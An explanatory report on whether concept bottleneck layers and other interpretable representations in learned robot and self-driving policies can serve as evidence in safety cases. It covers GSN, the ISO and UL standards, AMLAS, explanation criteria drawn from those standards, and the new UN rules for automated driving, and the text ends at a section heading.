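# Interpretable intermediate representations as evidence in safety cases for learned robots

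## Safety cases, learned robots and concept layers

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument explains how the evidence, which consists of records and test results, supports claims about the system. Rail, nuclear power and military aviation have used safety cases for decades. The developer writes the case, and an assessor or regulator reads it before deciding whether the system may run. *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu et al., 2024) uses a definition by the safety engineers Kelly and Weaver, which calls for a "clear, comprehensive and defensible" argument.

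This practice is harder to apply to learned robots. A learned robot is a machine, such as a self-driving car, that acts in the physical world and whose developers trained its perception or control from data. Its policy is the learned function that turns its observations into actions. Some policies have readable values between input and output, such as one that stands for "person in path". A set of these values is called a concept layer. Concept layers are attractive as evidence in a safety case because they seem to show an assessor why the robot acts as it does. Whether a layer actually shows this depends on where it sits in the policy and how the developers trained it.

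### A small safety case

One example is a robot that delivers parcels along pavements at walking pace and must stop for people. Its developer could set out the safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, publishes the current reference, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). If the robot used conventional software, a minimal safety case would have eight elements.

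| Label | Element and shape | Text | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal (rectangle) | The robot stops for people in its path | top of the tree |
| C1 | Context (rounded box) | Pavements in one town, by day, at up to 6 km/h | G1 |
| S1 | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argue separately over detecting people and over reacting to a detection | G1 |
| A1 | Assumption (oval marked "A") | The brakes perform as specified | S1 |
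| G2 | Goal | The robot detects any person in its path early enough to stop | S1 |
| Sn1 | Solution (circle) | Detection results on recorded pavement scenes | G2 |
| G3 | Goal | Every detection of a person leads to a stop command | S1 |
| Sn2 | Solution | Code review and unit tests of the stop function | G3 |

Each goal states a claim, and each solution points to evidence. Lines with solid arrowheads show support, and lines with hollow arrowheads link a goal or strategy to its context and assumptions. Loops are not allowed, so no goal can support itself, directly or indirectly. C1 gives a rough version of the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the developer designed the robot for.

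By drawing G2 and G3 under G1, the developer asserts that the two together are sufficient to establish G1. By placing Sn1 under G2, the developer also asserts that the recorded scenes are sufficient to establish reliable detection. An assessor can question either step, for example by asking whether the recordings include small children or people lying down. SCSC states that GSN only documents an asserted argument and that drawing the argument does not make it true.

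### What goes missing when the software is a trained network

Sn2 is easy to produce for a conventional program. Suppose a detection within two metres must trigger a stop. An engineer traces this requirement to the few lines of code that implement it, a reviewer reads those lines, and a test runs each branch. Engineers call this chain from requirement to code to test traceability, and much of the evidence in a software safety case is of this kind.

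If a network that maps camera images directly to wheel commands replaces the program, the robot's behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights that no engineer chose one by one. A reviewer can read the training code but won't find a stop function in the trained network. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, observe that the training data only partly make up for the lost traceability, because a dataset is at best an incomplete description of the problem. The written specification is usually incomplete too, and safety engineers call the gap between what developers intend and what they specify a semantic gap. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, add that conventional systems have established standards and mature verification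 methods, while systems with learned parts lacked validated equivalents.

Testing still works. Zhao and colleagues build their safety case mainly on the probability that the network fails on a random demand, weighting each input by how often it will occur in operation. They also use formal verification, but note that a proof of robustness around one input supports only a low-level claim. Such evidence bears on G1 as a whole, but strategy S1 has nothing to divide, because a policy that maps pixels directly to wheel commands has no separate detection whose accuracy Sn1 could record and no separate reaction for Sn2 to check. If the robot hits somebody in a test, the developer cannot easily tell whether it failed to perceive the person or perceived them and drove on.

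A readable layer between input and action could restore the division, which is the main reason such layers matter to safety cases. The division also gives a way to test them, because S1 is sound only if the reaction is based on the detection that the assessor can read.

### Four forms of readable layer

Developers and researchers get readable content from a learned policy in four main ways. The important differences for a safety case are whether the developer designed the policy to produce that content, and whether the policy has to compute its action from it.

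| Form | Designed in or found later | Must the action pass through it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded perception outputs (object boxes, maps) | Designed in | In classic modular systems, yes; in most end-to-end systems, no |
| Concept bottleneck | Designed in, or fitted onto a trained network | Yes, by construction |
| Features found inside a trained network | Found later | Unknown until somebody tests it |
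| Reasoning trace | Designed in | No; the trace may influence the action, and in some designs it comes after it |

Decoded perception outputs are the oldest of these. In a classic self-driving system, one module draws boxes around objects, another predicts their motion and a third plans, using only what the earlier modules pass on. End-to-end systems weaken this dependence. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) describes UniAD, a prominent 2023 research model that joins detection, mapping and planning in one network and passes learned vectors between the tasks. People can still read the boxes and maps, but the planner works from the vectors. Other systems drop the perception tasks and plan directly from image features; *NTR* (2026) calls these perception-free.

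Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model for its driverless taxis that produces both readable outputs (objects, semantic attributes and road-map elements) and learned embeddings, the dense vectors that carry information between components. The company uses the readable outputs to validate driving decisions on the road, run simulations and grade behaviour in training. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns of "black box failures" in pure end-to-end networks and describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Readable outputs can serve such a check well even when they do not explain the plan. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI, in *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, that the company keeps the embeddings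 because nobody can simply list a set of variables sufficient for driving well. This is a serious objection to any strict concept layer.

Developers who use a concept bottleneck accept that drawback. They choose a list of concepts, and the network must compute its output from those concepts alone. Motional, a self-driving company, worked with MIT researchers to run a concept-based network called CW-Net in a real car on a test track and on public roads around Las Vegas, with a safety operator at the wheel. The company states that if the car brakes, a given concept triggered the braking. A safety-case author would want to make that claim, but would need separate evidence to support it.

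The third form needs no change to the policy. Researchers search a trained network's internal activity for patterns that correspond to human concepts. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) does this for OpenVLA and π0.5, two vision-language-action (VLA) models, large models that take images and language as input and output robot actions. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) applies the approach to end-to-end driving models and finds that learned correlations without a coherent causal basis often affect their predictions. Finding such correlations before deployment is useful, but a feature found this way may be readable without influencing the model's actions.

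Reasoning traces are text that a model produces alongside an action to describe its inputs and explain the action. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA describes a driving model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short causal explanation, and then outputs a trajectory for about the next six seconds. The explanation can influence the trajectory, but the trajectory generator also uses the model's stored representation of the images and the prompt (*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, 2026).

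A little notation shows what this means. Write x for the observations, r for the trace and a for the action. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, distinguish two orders of generation:

- Think-then-act: p(r | x) · p(a | r, x)
- Decide-then-explain: p(a | x) · p(r | a, x)

In decide-then-explain, the model chooses the action before it writes the trace, so the trace cannot influence the action. In think-then-act, the model writes the trace first, and Lin and colleagues found that substituting a wrong trace drastically changed the decisions. But the action still depends on the input x as well as the trace r, as the term p(a | r, x) shows, so the model can also act on information it never wrote down. In a true bottleneck, the action would depend on the input only through the trace, and the term would be p(a | r).

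The need for speed gives designers another reason to avoid such a bottleneck. *TacitVLA* (2026) cites robot policies that run 0.3 to 0.5 times a second when they reason in text first, compared with 3 to 4 times a second for the same architecture without the text. Its own method uses reasoning as a training target but generates none before the action.

### The concept bottleneck, defined

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave this architecture its name and its standard form, building on earlier concept-based classifiers for faces and animals. The model has two halves. A concept predictor g maps the input x to k concept values, and a decision head f maps those values to the output:

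ŷ = f(g(x))

The input affects the output only through g(x). To train the model, the developer needs examples labeled with both the correct output y and the correct concepts c. The developer can start with almost any network, resize one layer to k units, one per concept, and add a training penalty for wrong concept values.

Two similar designs do not compute the output only from the concepts. A multitask model predicts the concepts and the output separately from the same input, so editing a predicted concept doesn't change the output. A model with a side channel computes the output from both the concepts and the input. Editing a concept then has some effect, but Koh and colleagues point out that nobody can cleanly change one concept, because the direct connection from the input may carry the same information. A diagram of either model can look much like a bottleneck, so an assessor should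 ask for the actual connections.

A bottleneck can also be added after a network has been trained. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes the concepts. A concept layer is then fitted onto the frozen network using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, and a new head is trained on that layer. This saves the labelling work, but the concept values are only as reliable as CLIP.

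Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two halves. They used knee x-rays, where the model predicts a severity grade from ten clinical concepts, and bird photographs, where it predicts one of 200 species from 112 attributes.

| Training | Predictor g learns from | Head f learns from | X-ray error (root mean square) | Bird error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Concept labels | True concept labels | 0.435 | 24.0% |
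| Sequential | Concept labels | Outputs of the finished g | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | Concept labels and final output | Outputs of g, while g is still learning | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | No concepts | No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the x-rays. It did on the birds, but joint training removed most of the increase. Joint training minimises a weighted sum, T(f(g(x)), y) + λ · C(g(x), c), where T is the penalty for wrong outputs and C is the penalty for wrong concepts. As λ goes to zero, the model becomes a standard network, and training no longer pushes its concepts to match their labels. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

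The model with the lowest error is not necessarily the best choice for a safety case. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) reports that independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, because the head learns what to do when a concept is actually true. But the head then has to work with predicted concepts, including mistakes it never saw in training. Sequential training removes this mismatch. Joint training lets errors in the final output change the concepts. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 on the x-rays and then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the error rose slightly because the head had learned to use values that no longer matched their labels.

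The developer must also decide what g passes to f. A soft layer passes scores, such as a probability of 0.83 for "person in path". A hard layer cuts each score at a threshold and passes yes or no; Costa de Araujo and colleagues used 0.5 in their traffic-sign classifier. Joint training usually keeps the scores, because a hard cut provides no useful gradient for training. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) define the terms more narrowly, using "hard" only for models that are both yes/no and independently trained, and "soft" for jointly trained models that pass probabilities. Scores preserve the predictor's uncertainty, but they allow leakage, in which the layer passes information beyond what the named concepts mean.

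### The delivery robot's four concepts

Suppose the developer rebuilds the delivery robot as a concept bottleneck. The input x consists of the current camera and range-sensor readings. The concept layer has four yes/no values: person in path, vehicle crossing, path edge near, and surface slippery. The output is a motion command: drive on, slow down or stop.

In one frame, for example, a child might step out from behind a parked van. The predictor g gives the scores 0.91, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.12, a threshold of 0.5 turns them into (yes, no, no, no), and the head f outputs "stop". If the first score had been 0.45, f would have received four "no" values and the robot would have driven on. The log would then show whether g or f had failed.

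Four yes/no values allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so an engineer can print the decision head's entire behaviour as a one-page table. "Person in path" is "yes" in eight of the sixteen rows, and the engineer can check that all eight lead to "stop". For a fixed head with no side channel, this verifies goal G3 from the small safety case more completely than most code reviews would. Soft scores make the input space continuous, so the table no longer covers every case.

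The sixteen rows provide no such support for G2. Developers still have to test on data whether g, a large trained network, outputs "yes" for "person in path" whenever a person is in the path. Dolgov's objection also applies, because none of the four concepts covers a fallen branch, a dog on a long lead or an open manhole. A developer who wants the robot to handle these must either add concepts to the list or add a side channel, which would forfeit the guarantee that the sixteen rows provide.

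An assessor might therefore want to accept claims about this robot ranging from "the head commands a stop whenever the first concept is yes", through "the first concept is yes whenever a person is in the path" and "nothing but the four concepts influences the command", to "the robot is acceptably safe on these pavements". If the assessor already has the results of ordinary driving tests, which of these claims would the concept layer help to establish, and how much would it add?

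## What safety standards ask of a learned component, and which explanations fit

Developers and assessors usually approach that question through published standards, which are voluntary unless a law or regulator refers to them. Road vehicles have the most detailed standards for learned components, and engineers working on other robots can borrow from them.

### Standards for cars

ISO 26262:2018 is the basic safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. It covers functional safety, which, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), addresses both random hardware faults and systematic faults, such as design errors. Developers start from hazards, derive safety requirements, pass these down to individual hardware and software parts, and then verify each level against its requirements, working back up. Engineers draw this sequence as a V. The standard does not mention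 explainability, and traceability leaves little need for it in conventional code.

A learned robot can hurt somebody even when its hardware works and its code has no bugs. Suppose low sun shines into the delivery robot's camera and the concept predictor outputs "no" for a person standing in the path. ISO 21448:2022, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers cases like this. The predictor's weakness is a functional insufficiency, a limit in specification or performance that can cause harm without anything breaking. Low sun is a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. Under ISO 21448, developers have to look for triggering conditions, evaluate the risk they create, and track which hazardous scenarios are known and which they may have missed. They can use any kind of explanation that helps with these tasks.

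ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. ISO published it in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard. It does not cover hazard analysis for the whole vehicle, and *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) notes that engineers must already have system-level requirements when they start on the AI part. ISO explains that AI applications vary too widely, and change too fast, for detailed requirements that would fit them all, so the specification concentrates on how to build an assurance argument for a particular project. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through an example for an object detector.

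Annex D of the specification includes explainability as a safety-related property. ISO marks the annex "informative", so a developer can conform without following it, but the annex may still influence the requirements. The engineering software company Ansys lists explainability, generalisation and robustness among the properties that developers consider when they derive requirements for a learned component.

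Clause 13.3 has more force. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, read it together with clause 6.7.1, which defines a chain of cause and effect: a triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, this produces an AI error, and the error propagates through the system. Clauses 13.3.1 to 13.3.3 require developers to identify the errors, faults and insufficiencies in such chains. For the delivery robot, one chain would be:

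low sun → poor detection of backlit people → "person in path" wrongly set to "no" → command "drive on" → collision

A developer who has to produce this chain must explain the robot's behaviour in some form, though the clause doesn't specify a method. ISO lists causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis among the techniques that can help.

ISO marked the specification for revision on 10 February 2026, and on 16 March it abandoned a proposal for a separate second part with general requirements. The revision has gaps to fill, particularly for large models. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) built a safety argument for a vehicle with a language model in its architecture and found the existing solutions in both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete.

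### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600 applies to the whole safety case. The current third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added autonomous trucks in March 2023. It covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, and the developer must produce a safety argument for the vehicle and everything its safety relies on, such as infrastructure and maintenance. Each clause lists prompts, which are topics the case should address. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes four grades of prompt, from mandatory to recommended, and quotes Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, as saying, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it."

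The standard does not require any particular technology, so a developer may cite a concept layer or do without one. It also sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk, as OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes. UL calls its requirements necessary but possibly not sufficient, so a developer who has answered every prompt may still have a weak case.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York, gives the most detailed instructions for the learned component itself. Each of the six stages in its method, AMLAS, supplies a GSN pattern, which is a partly blank argument that the developer completes with project details.

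| AMLAS stage | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which system safety requirements fall on the learned component, and in what environment |
| 2. Requirements | That the measurable requirements on the model capture those safety requirements |
| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, accurate, complete and balanced |
| 4. Learning | That the training process suits the requirements |
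| 5. Verification | That the model meets the requirements on inputs absent from its training data |
| 6. Deployment | That the component still meets the system requirements once it is part of the working system |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the first two stages with a stop-sign detector. From the braking distance and the number of signs a car meets, they derive three safety requirements: the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames with one within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in less than 1% of frames, and place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

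An assessor has to read such requirements carefully, as the first figure shows. A car at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in just under six seconds. At ten frames a second, the detector gets nearly 60 frames of the sign and may miss it in about three, which leaves plenty of time to stop. But if the developer pools the frames from all signs, a detector that fails on every frame of one sign in twenty also scores 95%.

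In stage 2 the team replaces the three requirements with one that a machine-learning engineer can test: a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard score reflects missed objects, false detections and how accurately the model draws a box around each object. It measures box accuracy by how much the predicted and true boxes overlap in the image, rather than by distance in metres, so the developer has to show that a model with a score of 0.90 also meets the 1.2-metre limit. Another requirement applies the same score in bad conditions. The team lists rain, fog, glare angle, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs, each at three or four levels, for 1,728 combinations.

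AMLAS is mainly for components that developers train offline from labelled examples. A concept predictor fits this well. The developer of the delivery robot could give "person in path" its own requirement, such as a detection rate within a stated distance, and take it through all six AMLAS stages. If a policy maps pixels directly to wheel commands, such a requirement could apply only to the whole policy. At a minimum, Paterson and colleagues ask for requirements on performance and robustness, but not on interpretability. They largely exclude generative models, and therefore most vision-language-action models.

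### Standards for other robots

Industrial robots have their own safety standard, ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers the installation around it. Protection comes mainly from specified safety functions, such as protective stops and limits on speed and force, so a manufacturer can often keep a learned policy outside them. The standard applies to industrial settings, so it doesn't cover a robot that delivers parcels on a public pavement.

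ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 is a technical report that applies to any sector and contains guidance but no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I, developers can supplement them with additional methods for Class II, and no suitable set of methods is yet known for Class III. The report also classifies how AI is used, from level A1, where it can make automated decisions within a safety-related system, to level D, where separation prevents it from affecting the safety function.

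Parts of one component can belong to different classes, which suits a concept bottleneck. The delivery robot's decision head has sixteen rows, so an engineer could rewrite it as ordinary code and argue for Class I. The concept predictor is a deep network and would be Class II at best. Both would be at level A1, because together they decide whether the robot stops.

TR 5469 defines explainability as the ability of a system to express the important factors behind its results in a form that people understand. It warns that the information a system gives about its decisions can be clear and coherent but inaccurate or incomplete. It also warns that understanding the middle layers of a deep network does not justify safe behaviour on its own, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate that understanding. A strict bottleneck removes the problem of unexplained layers for the decision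 head, but not for the concept predictor.

The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is meant to contain actual requirements. It began as a single document, which the committee later divided into parts. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

### Nineteen criteria for explanations

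None of these documents specifies which explanation method a developer should use. Priyadershi and colleagues tried to derive an answer from four of them: AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262. They rewrote the clauses that call for explanatory evidence as 19 testable criteria across seven stages of a system's life: hazard identification (four criteria), safety requirements (two), data management (three), model development (one), verification (two), runtime monitoring (three) and incident investigation (four).

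For example, the cause-and-effect chain in ISO/PAS 8800 became criterion H1, which requires an explanation to contain a directed causal path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. The team then judged whether the type of output produced by each of six explanation methods could satisfy each criterion, regardless of implementation quality. They rated each method "satisfies", "partial" or "fails" on each criterion.

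| Method | What it produces | Satisfies | Partial | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | Variables joined by arrows, with effect sizes | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | The route of an effect through a chain of causes | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | A changed input that would have changed the output | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | A ranking of input features by their share in a prediction | 4 | 6 | 9 |
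| Reasoning trace | Text that names an action, a target and a reason | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| GradCAM | A heat map over the image | 2 | 3 | 14 |

On H1, the structural causal model satisfies the criterion because its arrows have a direction. A counterfactual explanation gets a "partial" because it implies one path at a time and doesn't guarantee the path's direction. SHAP fails because it produces a ranked list, which contains no arrows however good the ranking is. Yet in a survey the team cites, which covers 84 papers on explainable driving systems, SHAP is the most common method and structural causal models do not appear.

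The theory behind these verdicts comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes three levels of causal question. The lowest is association, such as how often the robot stops when it is dark. The second is intervention, such as how the rate of stopping would change if somebody changed only the light. Pearl writes the expected result as E[Y | do(X = x)], where "do" marks a value that somebody set rather than observed. The third is the counterfactual, which concerns a single past event, such as whether the robot would have stopped before this collision if the sun had been behind it.

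Answers at the first level do not settle questions at the second. Suppose half of the delivery robot's recordings come from dark evenings and half from bright middays. People are in its path in 30% of the evening frames and 10% of the midday frames, and the robot stops for every person and for nothing else. It stops in 30% of dark frames and 10% of bright ones, so darkness predicts stopping. But if an engineer darkened every frame or brightened every frame, the robot would stop in 20% of them either way, so the light has no effect on stopping. Priyadershi and colleagues place SHAP, GradCAM and reasoning traces at the level of association, which means that none of them can establish the size of an effect or separate a root cause from a symptom.

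To compare methods at each stage, the team gave two points for "satisfies", one for "partial" and none for "fails". It then calculated the lead of the best causal method over the best of the other four:

gap = (best causal score − best non-causal score) / (2 × number of criteria)

Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum is eight points. The structural causal model scored eight and the best non-causal method, counterfactual explanation, scored three, a gap of 62.5% of the maximum. Incident investigation and data management each had a gap of 50%. The team treats causal methods as necessary wherever the gap is at least 30%, as it is at these three stages. At the other four stages, a non-causal method did as well or better. In runtime monitoring, for instance, the reasoning trace and the structural causal model both scored four out of six.

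### The pilot on driving clips

A method can produce the right type of output and still be wrong. For example, a structural causal model with every arrow reversed would get a full score on H1. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that the right type is necessary but not sufficient, and their pilot experiment shows how large the difference between the right type of output and a correct one can be.

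They compared how one NVIDIA vision-language-action model behaved on 1,996 real driving clips and on the same clips altered in seven ways: brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a partly covered sensor. They applied most alterations at several strengths, which gave 79,840 rows of data, or 40 for each clip. They ran SHAP and a structural causal model on these data, and used the driving model's own reasoning traces as the third method. Each method produced the type of output that the criteria predicted. The team calls this a sanity check, which is fair because a ranking method was almost bound to produce a ranking.

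The content was much weaker, because the causal model recovered only three of the seven causes that the team had itself introduced. An algorithm built the model from the data by drawing an arrow wherever a statistical test found a dependence. Across ten random splits of the clips, it always connected brightness, darkness and noise to changes in the planned trajectory, but never fog, motion blur, rain or the covered sensor. With a looser statistical threshold, it also recovered fog. The team attributes the other three misses to smaller effects and sparse data that this test handles badly.

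A much simpler analysis found all seven. The team compared trajectories on clean and altered clips and saw a difference for every type of alteration. The paper calls this comparison correlational, but that label seems wrong. The researchers had altered the clips themselves and left everything else in them the same, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense. The pilot's controlled experiment worked even though its attempt to rediscover causes from a table of data failed, which is encouraging for a developer who can run such experiments.

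Tracing a failure back to its cause was harder. The team trained a model to use the signals further down the chain to identify which alteration was responsible. It was right in 30.4% of cases, slightly less often than if it had always guessed the most common alteration (30.8%).

In one clip, an investigator relying on these explanations could miss the cause. The car is approaching a stop signal at low speed, and extra brightness moves its planned trajectory by more than 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible factors, and the causal model's anomaly signal pointed to a downstream symptom. The reasoning trace did not change, but the team had picked this clip from cases with an unchanged trace. Among the quarter of altered clips with the largest deviations, some part of the trace changed in only 48.4%.

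### How far the verdicts hold

All the authors work for NVIDIA, which also supplied the data and the driving model. The result does not obviously favor the company, since reasoning traces of the kind its driving model produces did worse than causal models at three stages. The bigger weakness is that the authors scored the methods themselves. They plan to have two or three outside raters score the methods blind, and have committed in advance to downgrading any verdict the raters contest.

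In the meantime, the paper tested how sensitive its verdicts are to the scoring. Changing the one score that matters most by one step reduces the gap to 50% for hazard identification, 37.5% for incident investigation and 33% for data management, so all three stay above the threshold. But a rater who reads a clause differently could change several scores at once. The paper lists five criteria, all at these three stages, that are based on freer interpretations of the standards than the rest. If an assessor rejects all five, the published scores still guarantee a gap of 50% for data management and at least 33% for incident investigation. The hazard identification verdict, which the paper ranks as its strongest, depends most on interpretation. Its guaranteed gap would be only 25%, because the causal model would have four points out of four and a rival could have up to three.

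The meaning of "causal" matters even more. Engineers often use the word for any well-reasoned account of how something went wrong, and in that sense a good reasoning trace might satisfy H1. Priyadershi and colleagues require Pearl's sense, and acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. Pearl's sense is the better choice for safety work because developers look for causes in order to remove them. A sun visor, for example, will help the delivery robot only if low sun causes the missed detections. Since other readings are possible, a developer who relies on this one should say so in the safety case.

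### Applying the criteria to a concept layer

Priyadershi and colleagues did not score concept layers, so the scores in the next table are this report's own, and no second rater has checked them. They apply to the strictest form of the delivery robot, which has yes/no concepts and no side channel. They cover runtime monitoring and two of the three stages where their paper finds causal methods necessary.

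| Criterion | What the concept layer provides | Score |
|---|---|---|
| H1 Directed cause-and-effect chain | The path from concept to command, but not from sunlight to concept | Partial |
| H2 Size of the effect | The exact effect of each concept on the command, but not of sunlight on the concept | Partial |
| H3 Control of confounding | Full control when an engineer sets a concept by hand; none for outside conditions | Partial |
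| H4 List of triggering conditions | None | Fails |
| RT1 Signal available at runtime | Four values in every frame | Satisfies |
| RT2 Detection of anomalies | Some contradictions, such as "no" for a person where the range sensor reports an obstacle | Partial |
| RT3 Continuously updated safety indicator | Raw material for one, such as a count of contradictions | Partial |
| I1 Location of the fault | Whether the predictor or the head went wrong | Satisfies |
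| I2 Root cause or symptom | The wrong concept, but not the reason it was wrong | Partial |
| I3 Known or unknown trigger | None | Fails |
| I4 Support for updating the safety case | A direct link from the failed part to goal G2 or G3 | Satisfies |

The concept layer scores three out of eight points for hazard identification, no better than counterfactual explanations. For runtime monitoring it scores four out of six, the same as the reasoning trace and the structural causal model. For incident investigation it scores five out of eight, one point more than the best non-causal method and three fewer than the causal model.

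The chain for low sun shows the reason for this pattern. The concept layer shows only the second half of the chain, from the wrong value of "person in path" to the command "drive on", and not how the sunlight led to the wrong value. Keeping the first three scores below "satisfies" is closer to the text of ISO/PAS 8800, which starts its chain with the triggering condition, a fact about the world outside the robot. An assessor who instead took the concept itself as the "input condition" of H1 could raise these scores to "satisfies", and hazard identification would then get six points.

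The scores also depend on the strict design. If the design adds a side channel, a log of the four values no longer shows whether the predictor or the head was at fault. The readable object boxes in most end-to-end driving systems have the same drawback. Features that researchers find inside a trained network do not support even the second half of the chain until an experiment shows that they affect the action.

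A developer can supply much of the first half with the kind of experiment that worked in the pilot. Suppose the developer takes 1,000 frames with a person in the path and adds low sun to each. The predictor misses the person in 20 of the original frames and 100 of the altered ones. Low sun then raises the miss rate in these frames by eight percentage points, provided the artificial glare resembles real glare. The sixteen rows of the head show what the robot does after each miss. Together, the two results give a directed chain with a measured effect, which neither the concept layer nor an ordinary driving test provides alone.

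This helps with H1, H2 and H3 for each condition the developer tests. It helps less with H4, because somebody must first think of low sun, wet leaves or a person in a dark coat. No experiment on the four concepts will reveal a hazard missing from the list, such as the open manhole.

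## What regulators accept for machine-learned components

In most countries, a public authority decides whether developers may run a robot, and following a standard does not by itself give them permission. Car manufacturers in the United States, however, certify their own vehicles. Few regulators have rules specific to machine learning, and even fewer ask for interpretability. Developers can therefore usually choose whether to use a concept layer, and its value depends on what the authority will accept as evidence.

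### The UN rules for self-driving vehicles

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, or WP.29, is the United Nations body that writes international rules for vehicles. On 24 June 2026 it adopted the first global rules for vehicles that perform the whole driving task themselves. It adopted the same requirements in two votes because its member countries belong to two different treaties.

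UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose parties include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Regulations under the treaty bind the countries that apply them, and those countries recognise each other's approvals, according to the law firm blog Inside Global Tech (2026). A manufacturer applies to a national type approval authority, which reviews the evidence. François Guichard, secretary of the working party that prepared the rules, told the news agency AFP that he expected them to enter into force in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026).

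Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is only a template for national law. It falls under a 1998 treaty whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. According to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each party is expected to start incorporating some or all of a new GTR into its law, or to tell WP.29 in writing why it cannot. Each country can also choose who checks compliance, and *The UN GTR for ADS*, from the security company AUTOCRYPT, names self-certification by manufacturers as one option.

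Both instruments require the same main evidence. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, which is its set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the driving system's life. It must test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and write a safety case to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them and report significant safety events. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that each vehicle must store safety-relevant data for later oversight.

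The law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft GTR, and describes the same structure of claims, arguments and evidence that the delivery robot's case has. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, as UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records. (UNECE is the UN commission that hosts WP.29.)

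A manufacturer can use evidence from a concept layer in a safety case, where it has to argue that good results will continue on roads nobody tested. Evidence about why the car brakes can support that argument, though it would not change the result of a fixed braking test. Sidley notes that the authority may require demonstrations, audits or more tests to check the argument.

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car gives way to people on crossings because a concept called "person on crossing" changes to "yes". An assessor could test this by having someone carry a large umbrella over a crossing on the test track at dusk and recording both the concept and the braking. If the car stops while the concept stays at "no", the car passes the braking test, but the manufacturer's explanation is wrong for that scene. The assessor would then want to know whether whatever made the car stop will also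 be there the next time.

A concept layer helps less with other parts of the file. Under a correction to the draft guidance in UNECE's *ADS*, the manufacturer must describe how it selected test scenarios to cover the reasonably foreseeable situations. The layer helps little with this, and it does not list triggering conditions either. A further proposal of June 2026, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. A road-vehicle manufacturer that ran a test like the delivery robot's low-sun experiment would then have to state the limits of its artificial glare.

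### Monitoring and the draft guidance

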